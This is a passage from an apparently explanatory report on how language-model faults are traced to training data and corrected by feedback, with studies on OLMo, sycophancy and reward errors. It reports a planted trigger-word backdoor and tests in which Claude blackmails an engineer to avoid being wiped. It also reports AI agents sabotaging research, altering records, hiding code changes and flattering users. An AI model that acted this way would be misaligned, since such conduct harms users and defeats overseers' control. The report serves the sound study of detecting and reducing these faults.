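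Faults are harder to trace in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples as it learns. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a fault in a small Qwen model by giving a bonus, early in training, to some outputs that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT". The model learned to output the word whenever a prompt contained "frobnitz". In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the boosted outputs and retraining cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing equally many random outputs changed nothing, so the boosted outputs were a cause of the behaviour.

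Several standard attribution methods seemed to work, picking out boosted outputs more than four times as often as chance. But so did a control that ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients. The methods had found the part of the run in which the model was learning at all, and within that part they did about as well as picking at random. When Nautiyal instead computed a separate gradient for each output, the results changed from one training run to the next. An engineer who relied on a single run could have blamed the wrong outputs because of a ranking that looked convincing.

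### A safety fault in OLMo 2

The most convincing success so far involves OLMo 2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published nearly everything about the model's training. OLMo 2 refuses most dangerous requests, but Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.63% of its responses were harmful. Before the last stage of training they studied, the rate was close to zero, with or without the formatting instruction.

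That stage used 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one marked as preferred. The answers came from 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them. Training on a pair makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Xiao and Aranguri compared activations instead of gradients. For each pair, they ran both answers through the model from before this stage and subtracted the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. This gives the direction in which the pair should push the model. They calculated a similar direction for the fault by subtracting the activations for refusals from those for harmful answers, then ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched. They had found the fault by grouping prompts and pairs with similar directions and reading the groups, without deciding in advance what to look for.

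Many of the top-ranked pairs were obviously defective because the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in several ways and repeated the training stage each time.

| Change to the preference data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
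| Switch the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Switch the labels of the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |
| Remove all data from four over-represented source models | 1.17% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs cut the fault by 63%, and switching their labels, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, cut it by 78%. Switching random pairs also helped, so part of the 78% reduction has little to do with the ranking. Switching 30,000 pairs also lowered the model's score on a set of maths problems from 72.5% to about 68%, regardless of which pairs were switched, while removing pairs did no measurable harm. Dropping the four source models was the most effective change. It may also be the most practical for a developer, because it only means no longer using a bad source of data.

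Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 of computing time, compared with $500 for having a language model rate how toxic each answer was. But when Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, the more expensive method worked better, reducing harmful responses to 3.48%, compared with 5.13% for the cheaper one. Someone who already knows that the problem comes from harmful answers being marked as preferred can find many of them by reading the data. The study covers one fault in one family of models, but Xiao and Aranguri changed the suspected cause, trained again and found that the fault shrank, a check that the goblin investigation lacks.

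### Faults without a guilty example

The same method failed on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 factual questions and objected whenever it answered correctly. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. Removing the 60,000 top-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

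The training data contained no obvious pairs to remove. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was typically asking the model to add or update something. Blank and colleagues found the cause in how the developers had produced the data. In about half of the pairs, every preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and every rejected answer from a small one. The large model generally gives better answers, but it is also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Training on the difference between the two models apparently passed on this weakness along with the better answers, even though hardly any single pair shows it.

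Two experiments support this explanation. OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time when it was trained only on the pairs from the two Qwen models. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also found that a random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of the data at random and the fault would remain. Searching for the examples responsible would fail here, however good the scores were. The useful fix is to choose two source models that are about equally sycophantic.

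Adding up scores for single examples can mislead even when the cause is narrower. If the chime network's training set contained the parked car with an open door twice, leaving out either copy alone would change nothing, so each would appear to have no influence, but leaving out both would bring the fault back. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites several studies in which sums of individual scores misjudged a group's effect.

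Stages of training also interact. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed sycophancy through the training of several open models and concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers had largely established it. On most tests, preference training added little or nothing. Blank and colleagues' results for OLMo 3 seem to contradict this, but they also found a slight decrease during preference training in another model, Tülu 3, whose preferred answers came from a mixture of models. The effect of preference training seems to depend on the recipe and on how researchers measure sycophancy. The swapped labels pushed OLMo 3 well below the 12% it started with, so a later stage can reduce a fault that an earlier one created. The stage where a developer can fix a fault therefore isn't always the stage that caused it.

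### Labelling the data in advance

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prepares a model for debugging during training, much as programmers add logging to a program before anything goes wrong. It gives every dataset a tag and trains the model on two versions of each example. One is the normal question and answer. The other has a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimises *L*(normal) + *βL*(debug), where *β* sets how much the debug versions count. Later, a developer can put the marker before any question, and the model will add a tag to its answer.

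Two models with 8 billion weights each gave the right tag about 96% of the time across five datasets, including medical questions, common misconceptions and biographies of invented authors. They also worked with much finer labels, such as a separate tag for each of 199 invented authors. A developer can also make the model refuse questions related to a dataset by putting that dataset's tag next to the marker. This worked nearly every time and rarely affected other questions, but it again only suppresses the answers.

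It is less clear whether the tags identify causes. A separate classifier with 1 billion weights, guessing the dataset from the text alone, was right about 98% of the time. Mo and colleagues argue that their models' tags reflect more than what each dataset looks like, because the tags stayed accurate when the answers were reduced to single letters. But their accuracy score measures whether the tag matches the dataset that a test question came from, not whether the behaviour would disappear if the model had not been trained on that dataset. For example, a goblin in an answer about medicine might get the medical tag even if other training caused it.

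The method also has to be in place before training, so it can't help with existing models. Mo and colleagues leave open whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources.

### Missing data or a deeper limit

Some faults come from what the training data lacks, and the AI agents in *WeightBench* could not recognise these from the weights. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related question with a "glass-ceiling test", which deliberately breaks a basic rule of machine learning by adding the test questions and their answers to the training data. If the model still fails, more data of that kind probably won't help. If it succeeds, it had probably seen too few such examples.

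The IBM researchers tried this with one of the company's Granite models, which was bad at writing database queries in a language called GraphQL. It got about 20% right, and better prompts raised this only to 27%. With the test data included in training, it reached 96%. The team then trained it without the test data, on 10,000 other examples, and it reached about 50%. Mixing those examples into roughly a million others on general and technical subjects brought it to about 60%.

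The gap between 60% and 96% is a reason for caution. A model can pass the glass-ceiling test by memorising the answers, so a pass is less informative than a failure. A pass shows that the network can produce the right output, but not that it can learn the general skill from a reasonable amount of data.

In another of IBM's cases, a Granite model meant to fill in missing pieces of code wrote largely correct code but often got the indentation wrong. The team found that the training data had been cut at logical boundaries, so the missing pieces rarely contained any indentation to learn from. They cut the code at random points instead and trained again, and the share of correct first attempts at single missing lines rose from 15% to 72%. The fault came from an ordinary decision about how to split text, which was easy to change once somebody had noticed it.

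### Who can check

Confirming the cause of a fault usually requires retraining the model. Xiao and Aranguri tested only one fault thoroughly because every change to the data required another full run of preference training. For a fault that began in pretraining, the same check would require repeating pretraining, the largest stage. Smaller models take less compute to retrain, but a cause found in a small model may not apply to a large one.

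Outsiders usually can't run the check, however much they spend. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because it was the only recent, competitive family of open models whose developers had released the data from the later training stages and the intermediate versions of the model. Other companies often publish only the weights, which are enough to edit the model but not to trace a fault to its source. ChatGPT's users could count the mentions of goblins, and Codex's users could read the instruction that banned them, but only OpenAI could look up the reward used in training.

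## How does feedback change a network, and which faults does it fix well?

Developers can correct a fault without knowing its cause if they have better answers to train on or a judge who can tell better answers from worse ones. The calculation that turns this feedback into weight changes explains much about which faults disappear and which remain.

### Three update rules

Given a prompt *x*, the network gives the answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*|*x*). It writes the answer one token at a time, so log *p*(*y*|*x*) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The gradient ∇log *p*(*y*|*x*) has one number per weight, which measures how fast log *p*(*y*|*x*) rises as that weight increases. The rules below all move the weights along such gradients, with a step size *η*.

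Supervised fine-tuning starts from a good answer, *y*⁺, which a person or another model has written:

change in weights = *η* ∇log *p*(*y*⁺|*x*)

Each step makes the good answer more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, notes that pretraining uses the same rule. In fine-tuning, developers don't train the network on the prompt's tokens, so it learns to write answers rather than users' questions. They also take smaller steps. For OLMo 2, the largest step size in fine-tuning was a thirtieth of the largest in pretraining.

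People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single score *r* for an answer. The reward model estimates the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as *σ*(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the estimate is 73%. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same estimate because it depends only on the difference.

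A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without a separate reward model and applies each choice directly to the network:

change in weights = *ηβw* [∇log *p*(*y*⁺|*x*) − ∇log *p*(*y*⁻|*x*)]

Here *y*⁻ is the rejected answer and *β* is a constant. The factor *w* starts at one half and shrinks as the network learns to favour the preferred answer more than it did before this training. The rule makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, but not necessarily more likely overall. According to Lambert, both probabilities often fall, and the rejected answer's falls further. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody judged.

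In reinforcement learning, the network writes the answer itself and receives a reward *R*:

change in weights = *η* (*R* − *b*) ∇log *p*(*y*|*x*)

The baseline *b* is typically the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. If the network writes four answers that score 1, 1, 0 and 0, each good answer has a baseline of 1/3 and gets a push of 2/3. Each bad answer has a baseline of 2/3 and gets a push of −2/3. If all four answers score the same, every push is zero and the network learns nothing from that prompt, even if all four are bad.

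### A score for the answer, a change to every weight

A reward is a single number for a whole answer. If a 300-token solution to a maths problem contains one arithmetic slip and scores 0, the simpler methods penalise all 300 tokens equally, including the 299 that were fine. Training relies on averaging over many solutions to correct for this. A phrase that appears as often in good solutions as in bad ones is rewarded and penalised about equally, while the slip appears only in bad ones. Some methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train a second network to estimate at each token how well the answer will turn out, which lets them treat tokens differently. But that estimate is also learned and can be wrong.

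The gradient then spreads the adjustment for each token over the weights. If a token's score is *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂, where the activations *a*₁ and *a*₂ are 1 and 3, the second weight changes three times as much as the first because its activation is three times as large. This doesn't mean the second weight is three times as responsible for the error. It might belong to a useful feature that happened to be active. The rule that trained the chime network also adjusted weights according to activity, but more crudely, by changing the weight of every input that was on.

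Training a network on feedback is like responding to a failing test by adjusting every line of code that ran, in proportion to each line's effect on the output. A programmer wouldn't accept that as debugging, but it is practical for a network because nobody has to locate the fault and many small adjustments can add up to a better model. However, neither the judge nor the training software identifies what caused the bad answer.

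### Two rules with the same reward

A judge who sees only answers can't tell a good rule from a bad one if both lead to the same answers. For example, suppose a telephone assistant should read out order details only if the caller gives the right PIN. If every training caller with the right PIN is polite and every one with the wrong PIN is rude, the rules "share if the PIN is right" and "share if the caller is polite" earn the same reward.

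Suppose a tiny network shares the details with probability *σ*(*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*Q*), where *P* is 1 for a right PIN and −1 for a wrong one, and *Q* is 1 for a polite caller and −1 for a rude one. Earlier training has left it with *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 2, so its decision depends only on politeness. Since *P* and *Q* are equal in every training call, each update changes both weights by the same amount. After a while, the weights might be 3 and 5.

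| Caller | Chance of sharing before | Chance of sharing after |
|---|---|---|
| Right PIN, polite | 88% | 99.97% |
| Wrong PIN, rude | 12% | 0.03% |
| Wrong PIN, polite | 88% | 88% |
| Right PIN, rude | 12% | 12% |

The assistant is now almost perfect on the training calls, shown in the first two rows, but a polite thief succeeds exactly as often as before. The thief's success depends on the difference between the two weights, which stays at 2 however long the training continues. All three update rules have this problem. In a large network, gradient descent may well favour learning one rule over the other, but that tendency comes from the network and its earlier training, because the rewards are identical for both.

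As with the chime network, the remedy is to add an example on which the rules disagree, such as a polite caller with the wrong PIN. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) calls an example diagnostic if only one of the candidate rules fits it. If eight rules fit everything so far, one example that contradicts seven of them narrows down the rules more than ten thousand further examples on which all eight agree. Such an example is hard to find because the developer usually has to suspect first which wrong rule the network has learned.

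### Why rare faults get weak corrections

When a network chooses between two answers, reinforcement learning can give a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The network picks the right answer with probability *p* = *σ*(*z*), so training should raise the score *z*. Each right pick pushes *z* up by 1 − *p*, and each wrong pick leaves *z* unchanged because the reward is 0. The average push is therefore *p*(1 − *p*). A baseline makes the individual pushes less erratic but does not change the average.

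At *p* = 0.5, the average push is 0.25. At *p* = 0.0001, it is about 0.0001, or roughly 2,500 times weaker, even though the network is wrong nearly every time and has the most room to improve.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this for language models. The average gradient for a prompt is at most 6*Lγs*^(2/3), where *L* is the length of the answer, *γ* measures how strongly the network's token scores respond to its weights, and *s* is the standard deviation of the reward across the network's answers. If nearly all its answers to a prompt earn the same reward, good or bad, both *s* and the gradient are close to zero.

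The other two rules behave differently in the same two-answer example. The preference column assumes *β* = 0.1 and a network at the start of training. Step sizes differ between methods, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Chance of the right answer | Push from an example answer, 1 − *p* | Average push from rewards, *p*(1 − *p*) | Push from a preference pair, *β*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
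| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

In the top row, the network almost never gives the right answer, so showing it the right answer works far better than waiting for it to produce one by chance. Razin and colleagues saw this in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, three of which had many prompts with low rewards that hardly varied. Reinforcement learning did little for those prompts. Larger steps and more random sampling didn't adequately fix the problem. Neither did the usual optimiser, Adam, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with varied rewards still dominate. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand did help. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. The experiments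 used small models from around 2019, but their proof applies to models of any size.

The bottom row describes a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers. At that rate, a service that gives ten million answers a day would produce a thousand faulty ones. Example answers barely help, because they show the network what it already does. Rewards barely help either, because 99.4% of 64-answer batches contain no instance of the fault to punish.

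Preference pairs avoid this problem because the developer supplies the faulty answer instead of waiting for the network to produce it, but somebody must already have found the fault. Developers can also look for prompts that provoke the fault. If it appears in one answer in ten on those prompts, the average push from rewards rises about 900-fold, to 0.09.

Faults can also be rare because the prompts that trigger them are rare. Donoway and colleagues show that when a rule applies to a small share of inputs, learning it improves the average result only in proportion to that share. A developer who watches the average score could miss both the fault and the failure to correct it.

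### From text predictor to assistant

The best-known success of correction by feedback is the chatbot. After pretraining, a language model continues a text instead of answering questions. Lambert gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with loosely related text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through feedback training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

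OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard recipe for training language models with human feedback in 2022. Its developers fine-tuned a model on good answers, trained a reward model on people's preferences, and then used reinforcement learning to make the fine-tuned model's answers score higher. The first stage alone changes a model's behavior a great deal. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a small OLMo 2 model trains on No Robots, a collection of roughly 10,000 examples written by people. At first it rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred updates it answers the same prompts concisely and stops.

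This fault was ideal for feedback because it appeared in response to almost any question, anyone could recognise it, and the pretrained model already contained the facts and grammar needed for a good answer.

### Where the blackmail came from

A harder case comes from a test in which Claude works as an email agent at a fictional company. It reads that a man named Kyle is about to have it wiped and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle backs down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. A longer account of the same work, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and what reduced the rate.

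They considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Other training, for example on capabilities, might have had a harmful side effect. Or the behaviour might have come from pretraining, which includes many science fiction stories about scheming AIs, and later training had never addressed this kind of situation. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test Claude acts on its own through software tools.

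The team put a smaller Claude model through a reduced version of its later training, focusing on the data meant to teach good behaviour. Misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off. If that data had been rewarding blackmail, misbehaviour should have risen. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if part of its good behaviour were tied to the name.

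The researchers also took a pretrained model and trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before giving it ordinary chat training. None of the stories was written to be about blackmail, but the model misbehaved much less in the tests than a model trained without them.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that pretraining was largely responsible. The evidence is consistent with this but not decisive. The reinforcement learning in these experiments used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the results provide little evidence about side effects from training on capabilities. The experiments with stories show that new material of this kind can reduce the behaviour, but not that old material of this kind caused it.

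### Refusals and reasons

The team tried the obvious fix of training on scenarios like the test. They had Claude generate thousands of situations in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival system. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of Claude's responses to these situations, keeping only those in which it did nothing wrong. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

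The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for instance to weigh uncertainty carefully and work openly within established rules. They removed the instruction before training. Claude again did nothing wrong in any example, but it discussed its reasons at more length. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
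|---|---|---|
| No extra data | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, plain good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The update rules suggest why the plain responses did so little. Claude wrote the responses itself and already behaved well most of the time, so training on them mostly made likely text a little likelier. The responses also fitted many rules the model could have learned. An AI that leaves a rival system alone might be honest, or might just have learned not to touch rival systems. A paragraph about why sabotage would be wrong fits fewer rules, and supervised fine-tuning trains on every token of it. Kutasov and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that the better data teaches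 ethical reasoning and not just correct actions, but they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

The last row of the table covers the "difficult advice" data, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, explains who should take part in the decision and suggests quick automatic action only for steps that are easy to reverse. These conversations look nothing like the blackmail test, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled it.

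The quality of the responses mattered a lot. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra data. Rewriting a response this way changes more than the reasons it gives, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reasons.

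On a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour, the model trained on the advice data also did better overall than models trained on test-like scenarios. The released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

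### Training on documents

Anthropic next tried to teach the constitution directly by training pretrained models on generated documents about it, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about admirable AIs. The largest and best-constructed mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in an experimental model. When the team continued with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, the models that had started out better behaved continued to behave better than the others.

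*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives a reason not to expect too much of this approach. In midtraining, a model trains on documents, here about a charter of rules, before the usual fine-tuning. The effect carried over inconsistently to rules that the later fine-tuning didn't cover. The researchers suspected that much of the benefit came from documents that showed a model obeying the rules in question. When they replaced those documents with an equal amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models they tested. So explaining a principle may work best alongside examples of following it, which is also Anthropic's view.

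According to Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and every Claude model since have scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence that Haiku 4.5 behaves better in general, because it trained on scenarios similar to the test. It is stronger evidence for models from Opus 4.5 onwards, which did not train on such scenarios. But Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote during the test that it suspected it was being tested, so good behaviour on the test is an imperfect guide to behaviour in real use.

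### Eliciting and teaching

Feedback can draw out an ability that a network already has, which researchers call eliciting, or build one that was missing, which they call teaching. The two can look the same from outside, because in both cases the network fails before training and succeeds afterwards.

Donoway and colleagues propose telling them apart by how much information the network had to absorb. Their measure, excess description length, treats prediction as compression. If a network gives the correct answer a probability *q*, its error on that answer is −log₂ *q* bits, so a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit and a confident correct answer costs almost nothing. For *n* training examples,

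excess description length = (*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂ + … + *ℓ*ₙ) − *n* × *ℓ*(final)

Each *ℓ* in the brackets is the network's error on an example just before it trains on that example. The last term is the finished network's average error on fresh examples, multiplied by *n*.

Two networks could both start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with an error of 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits after 100 examples. If one learns the task from a single example, its errors add up to 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves a measure of 0.9 bits. If the other improves steadily, its error averages 0.55 bits and its measure is 55 − 10 = 45 bits. Their results before and after training are identical, but the slower network absorbed 50 times as much information. When the answers are random, there is nothing to learn and the measure is about zero, even if the network memorises them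 all.

*Bits That Count* found the same kind of gap in real language models. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, and in many cases one example was enough to reach much of a model's maximum score. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited the number of weights that training could change. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A change that small is more likely to bring out a skill the model already had than to add a new one.

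There is also evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment in which models first learned a skill such as multiplication. Training on a related task, which had previously looked like teaching, then looked like eliciting and needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. However, the measure depends on the training method, doesn't reveal how a network gets its answers, and so far covers only supervised fine-tuning.

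Lambert compares eliciting to the work of a Formula 1 team that starts the year with a new chassis and spends the season improving everything around it. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of one small model, OLMoE, from 35 to 48 by changing little except the training after pretraining. But Lambert expects the comparison to hold mainly for light training. With enough reinforcement learning, a model can go well beyond what it could do at the start. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, used about 5% as much computing time for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that share has been growing across the industry.

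Teaching by fine-tuning can be slow, as IBM found with its Granite model and GraphQL queries. How well a model learns new facts can also depend on the format of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues turned each document about Claude's constitution into a question from a user and an answer from Claude, then trained some models on the documents and others on the conversations. The models trained on documents remembered the content better and made up less. The difference was small on open-ended questions about values, which depend more on behaviour than on memory.

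The researchers' explanation is that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while chat examples mostly teach it how to use facts it has already learned. If a chat example contains a fact the model lacks, the model might learn either the fact or that the assistant invents things when asked about that topic. They haven't tested this directly. If it is right, fine-tuning a chatbot on correct answers to questions it can't answer could make it invent things more often.

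### When feedback is likely to work

The small Qwen model that kept writing "Wait" looks like a good candidate for feedback. It could already solve the problems, and it finished often enough to receive some rewards. It got 7.9% of answers correct, which in the two-answer example would give an average push of 0.07, weaker than the maximum of 0.25 but far from zero. A short program can check the final answer, and the fault occurs on the same kind of maths problem that training would use.

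Before trying feedback on another fault, a developer can sample many answers to the same prompts. If a few are right, the model probably has the ability, and reinforcement learning can reward those answers. If none are right, the developer should first train the model on example answers. If it still fails on new prompts after thousands of examples, it may lack knowledge that should be taught in an earlier stage of training. The samples also show how often the fault appears. If it never appears, the developer has to find prompts that provoke it or write the faulty answer for a preference pair.

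The judge also has to recognise the fault. In the blackmail work, the team also tried filtering Claude's responses with the preference model that Anthropic used as a judge in ordinary training. This worked less well than the method that cut the rate from 22% to 15%, probably because the preference model had learned little about what counts as good behaviour when an AI acts on its own. A judge can also reward the fault, as OpenAI's did with the goblins.

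Even with a good judge, the training has to cover the situations in which people will use the model, though this doesn't always require realistic copies of them. Anthropic took ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools, which Claude never needed. Claude's behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster with these additions. But training can't cover every situation. A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that the company has made substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, but also describes AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript in other simulated workplaces.

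## What happens when the feedback is wrong or cannot see the fault?

The update rules don't check whether a reward is right. If a judge gives the worse of two answers the higher score, training makes that answer more likely, and the average reward rises as it would in a successful run, with no error message. Judged by average reward, the reward that made ChatGPT mention goblins so often was working well.

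### A reward for pleasing the user

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* at first attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account.

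OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update made several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

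This can happen even when every signal is sensible. For example, a user might ask about a bad business plan, and the model could answer candidly or flatter them.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total, weighted 80/20 | Total, weighted 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer under the first set of weights and the flattering one under the second, although the score each signal gives each answer does not change.

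OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing the results with the old model's, and people seemed to like it. But the figures OpenAI looks at in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, so the test partly measured the same thing as the new reward, and a model that had learned to win approval should pass it easily.

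The only warning came from the expert testers who chat with each model before launch, some of whom reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. The company launched the model on the strength of good metrics despite the testers' vague impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The rollback was quick because OpenAI could stop using the new weights without working out what they had learned.

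The company then promised to let personality or honesty problems block a launch even when the metrics were good, give hands-on testing more weight, and test for sycophancy before each launch. For GPT-5, released that August, it also scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward to train the model to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast version were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

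So feedback can reduce this fault once the judge checks for it. The score is weaker evidence about kinds of ingratiation it doesn't cover, and users still found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar.

### A mistake in the answer key

Feedback can be wrong even when the check is very simple. The reward for maths problems often comes from comparing the final answer with an answer key, and some keys contain mistakes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the effect of one such mistake.

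The problem asked for the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24 cm², but training had rewarded 48. In the transcript, Claude repeatedly works out that the area is 24, writes 48, notices the mistake and tries again. At one point it writes, "I think a demon has possessed me." Its last line of working gives 24, but its final answer is 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing".

The reinforcement learning rule suggests how a wrong key could do this. Suppose a network answers the triangle problem eight times, once with 48 and seven times with 24. The 48 gets a push of 1, and each 24 gets a push of −1/7. The reward also covers the whole solution, so one that correctly derives 24 and then states 48 earns full marks. Enough of these updates could teach the network to write 48 for this problem without damaging its ability to calculate areas.

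Anthropic's researchers found evidence that Claude had memorised the wrong answer. Using an attribution graph, they traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was active while Claude was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. They also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, and its description for one token of the problem included "the standard answer is 48".

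The conflict was visible only because Claude could work out the right answer. If a problem is too hard for the model, a wrong key may teach it a wrong answer, and its written reasoning would show no sign of the error.

In its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of that model's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also reports that a feature for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, but this figure doesn't measure thrashing, because the feature was also active in many other long stretches of reasoning. When Mythos Preview thrashes, it usually recovers and gives the right answer, though it occasionally gives up and returns something like an empty list.

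The same card revises Anthropic's earlier explanation, which attributed thrashing to wrong answer keys. Anthropic has since seen thrashing elsewhere, such as in code, where Claude tries to write one variable name but keeps writing another. It now thinks that many kinds of memorised sequences can cause the behaviour. The triangle remains a well-supported case of a wrong reward, but an engineer who sees thrashing can't assume that the answer key was wrong.

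### When guessing always pays

A reward can also reinforce a fault even when it contains no mistakes. Language models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

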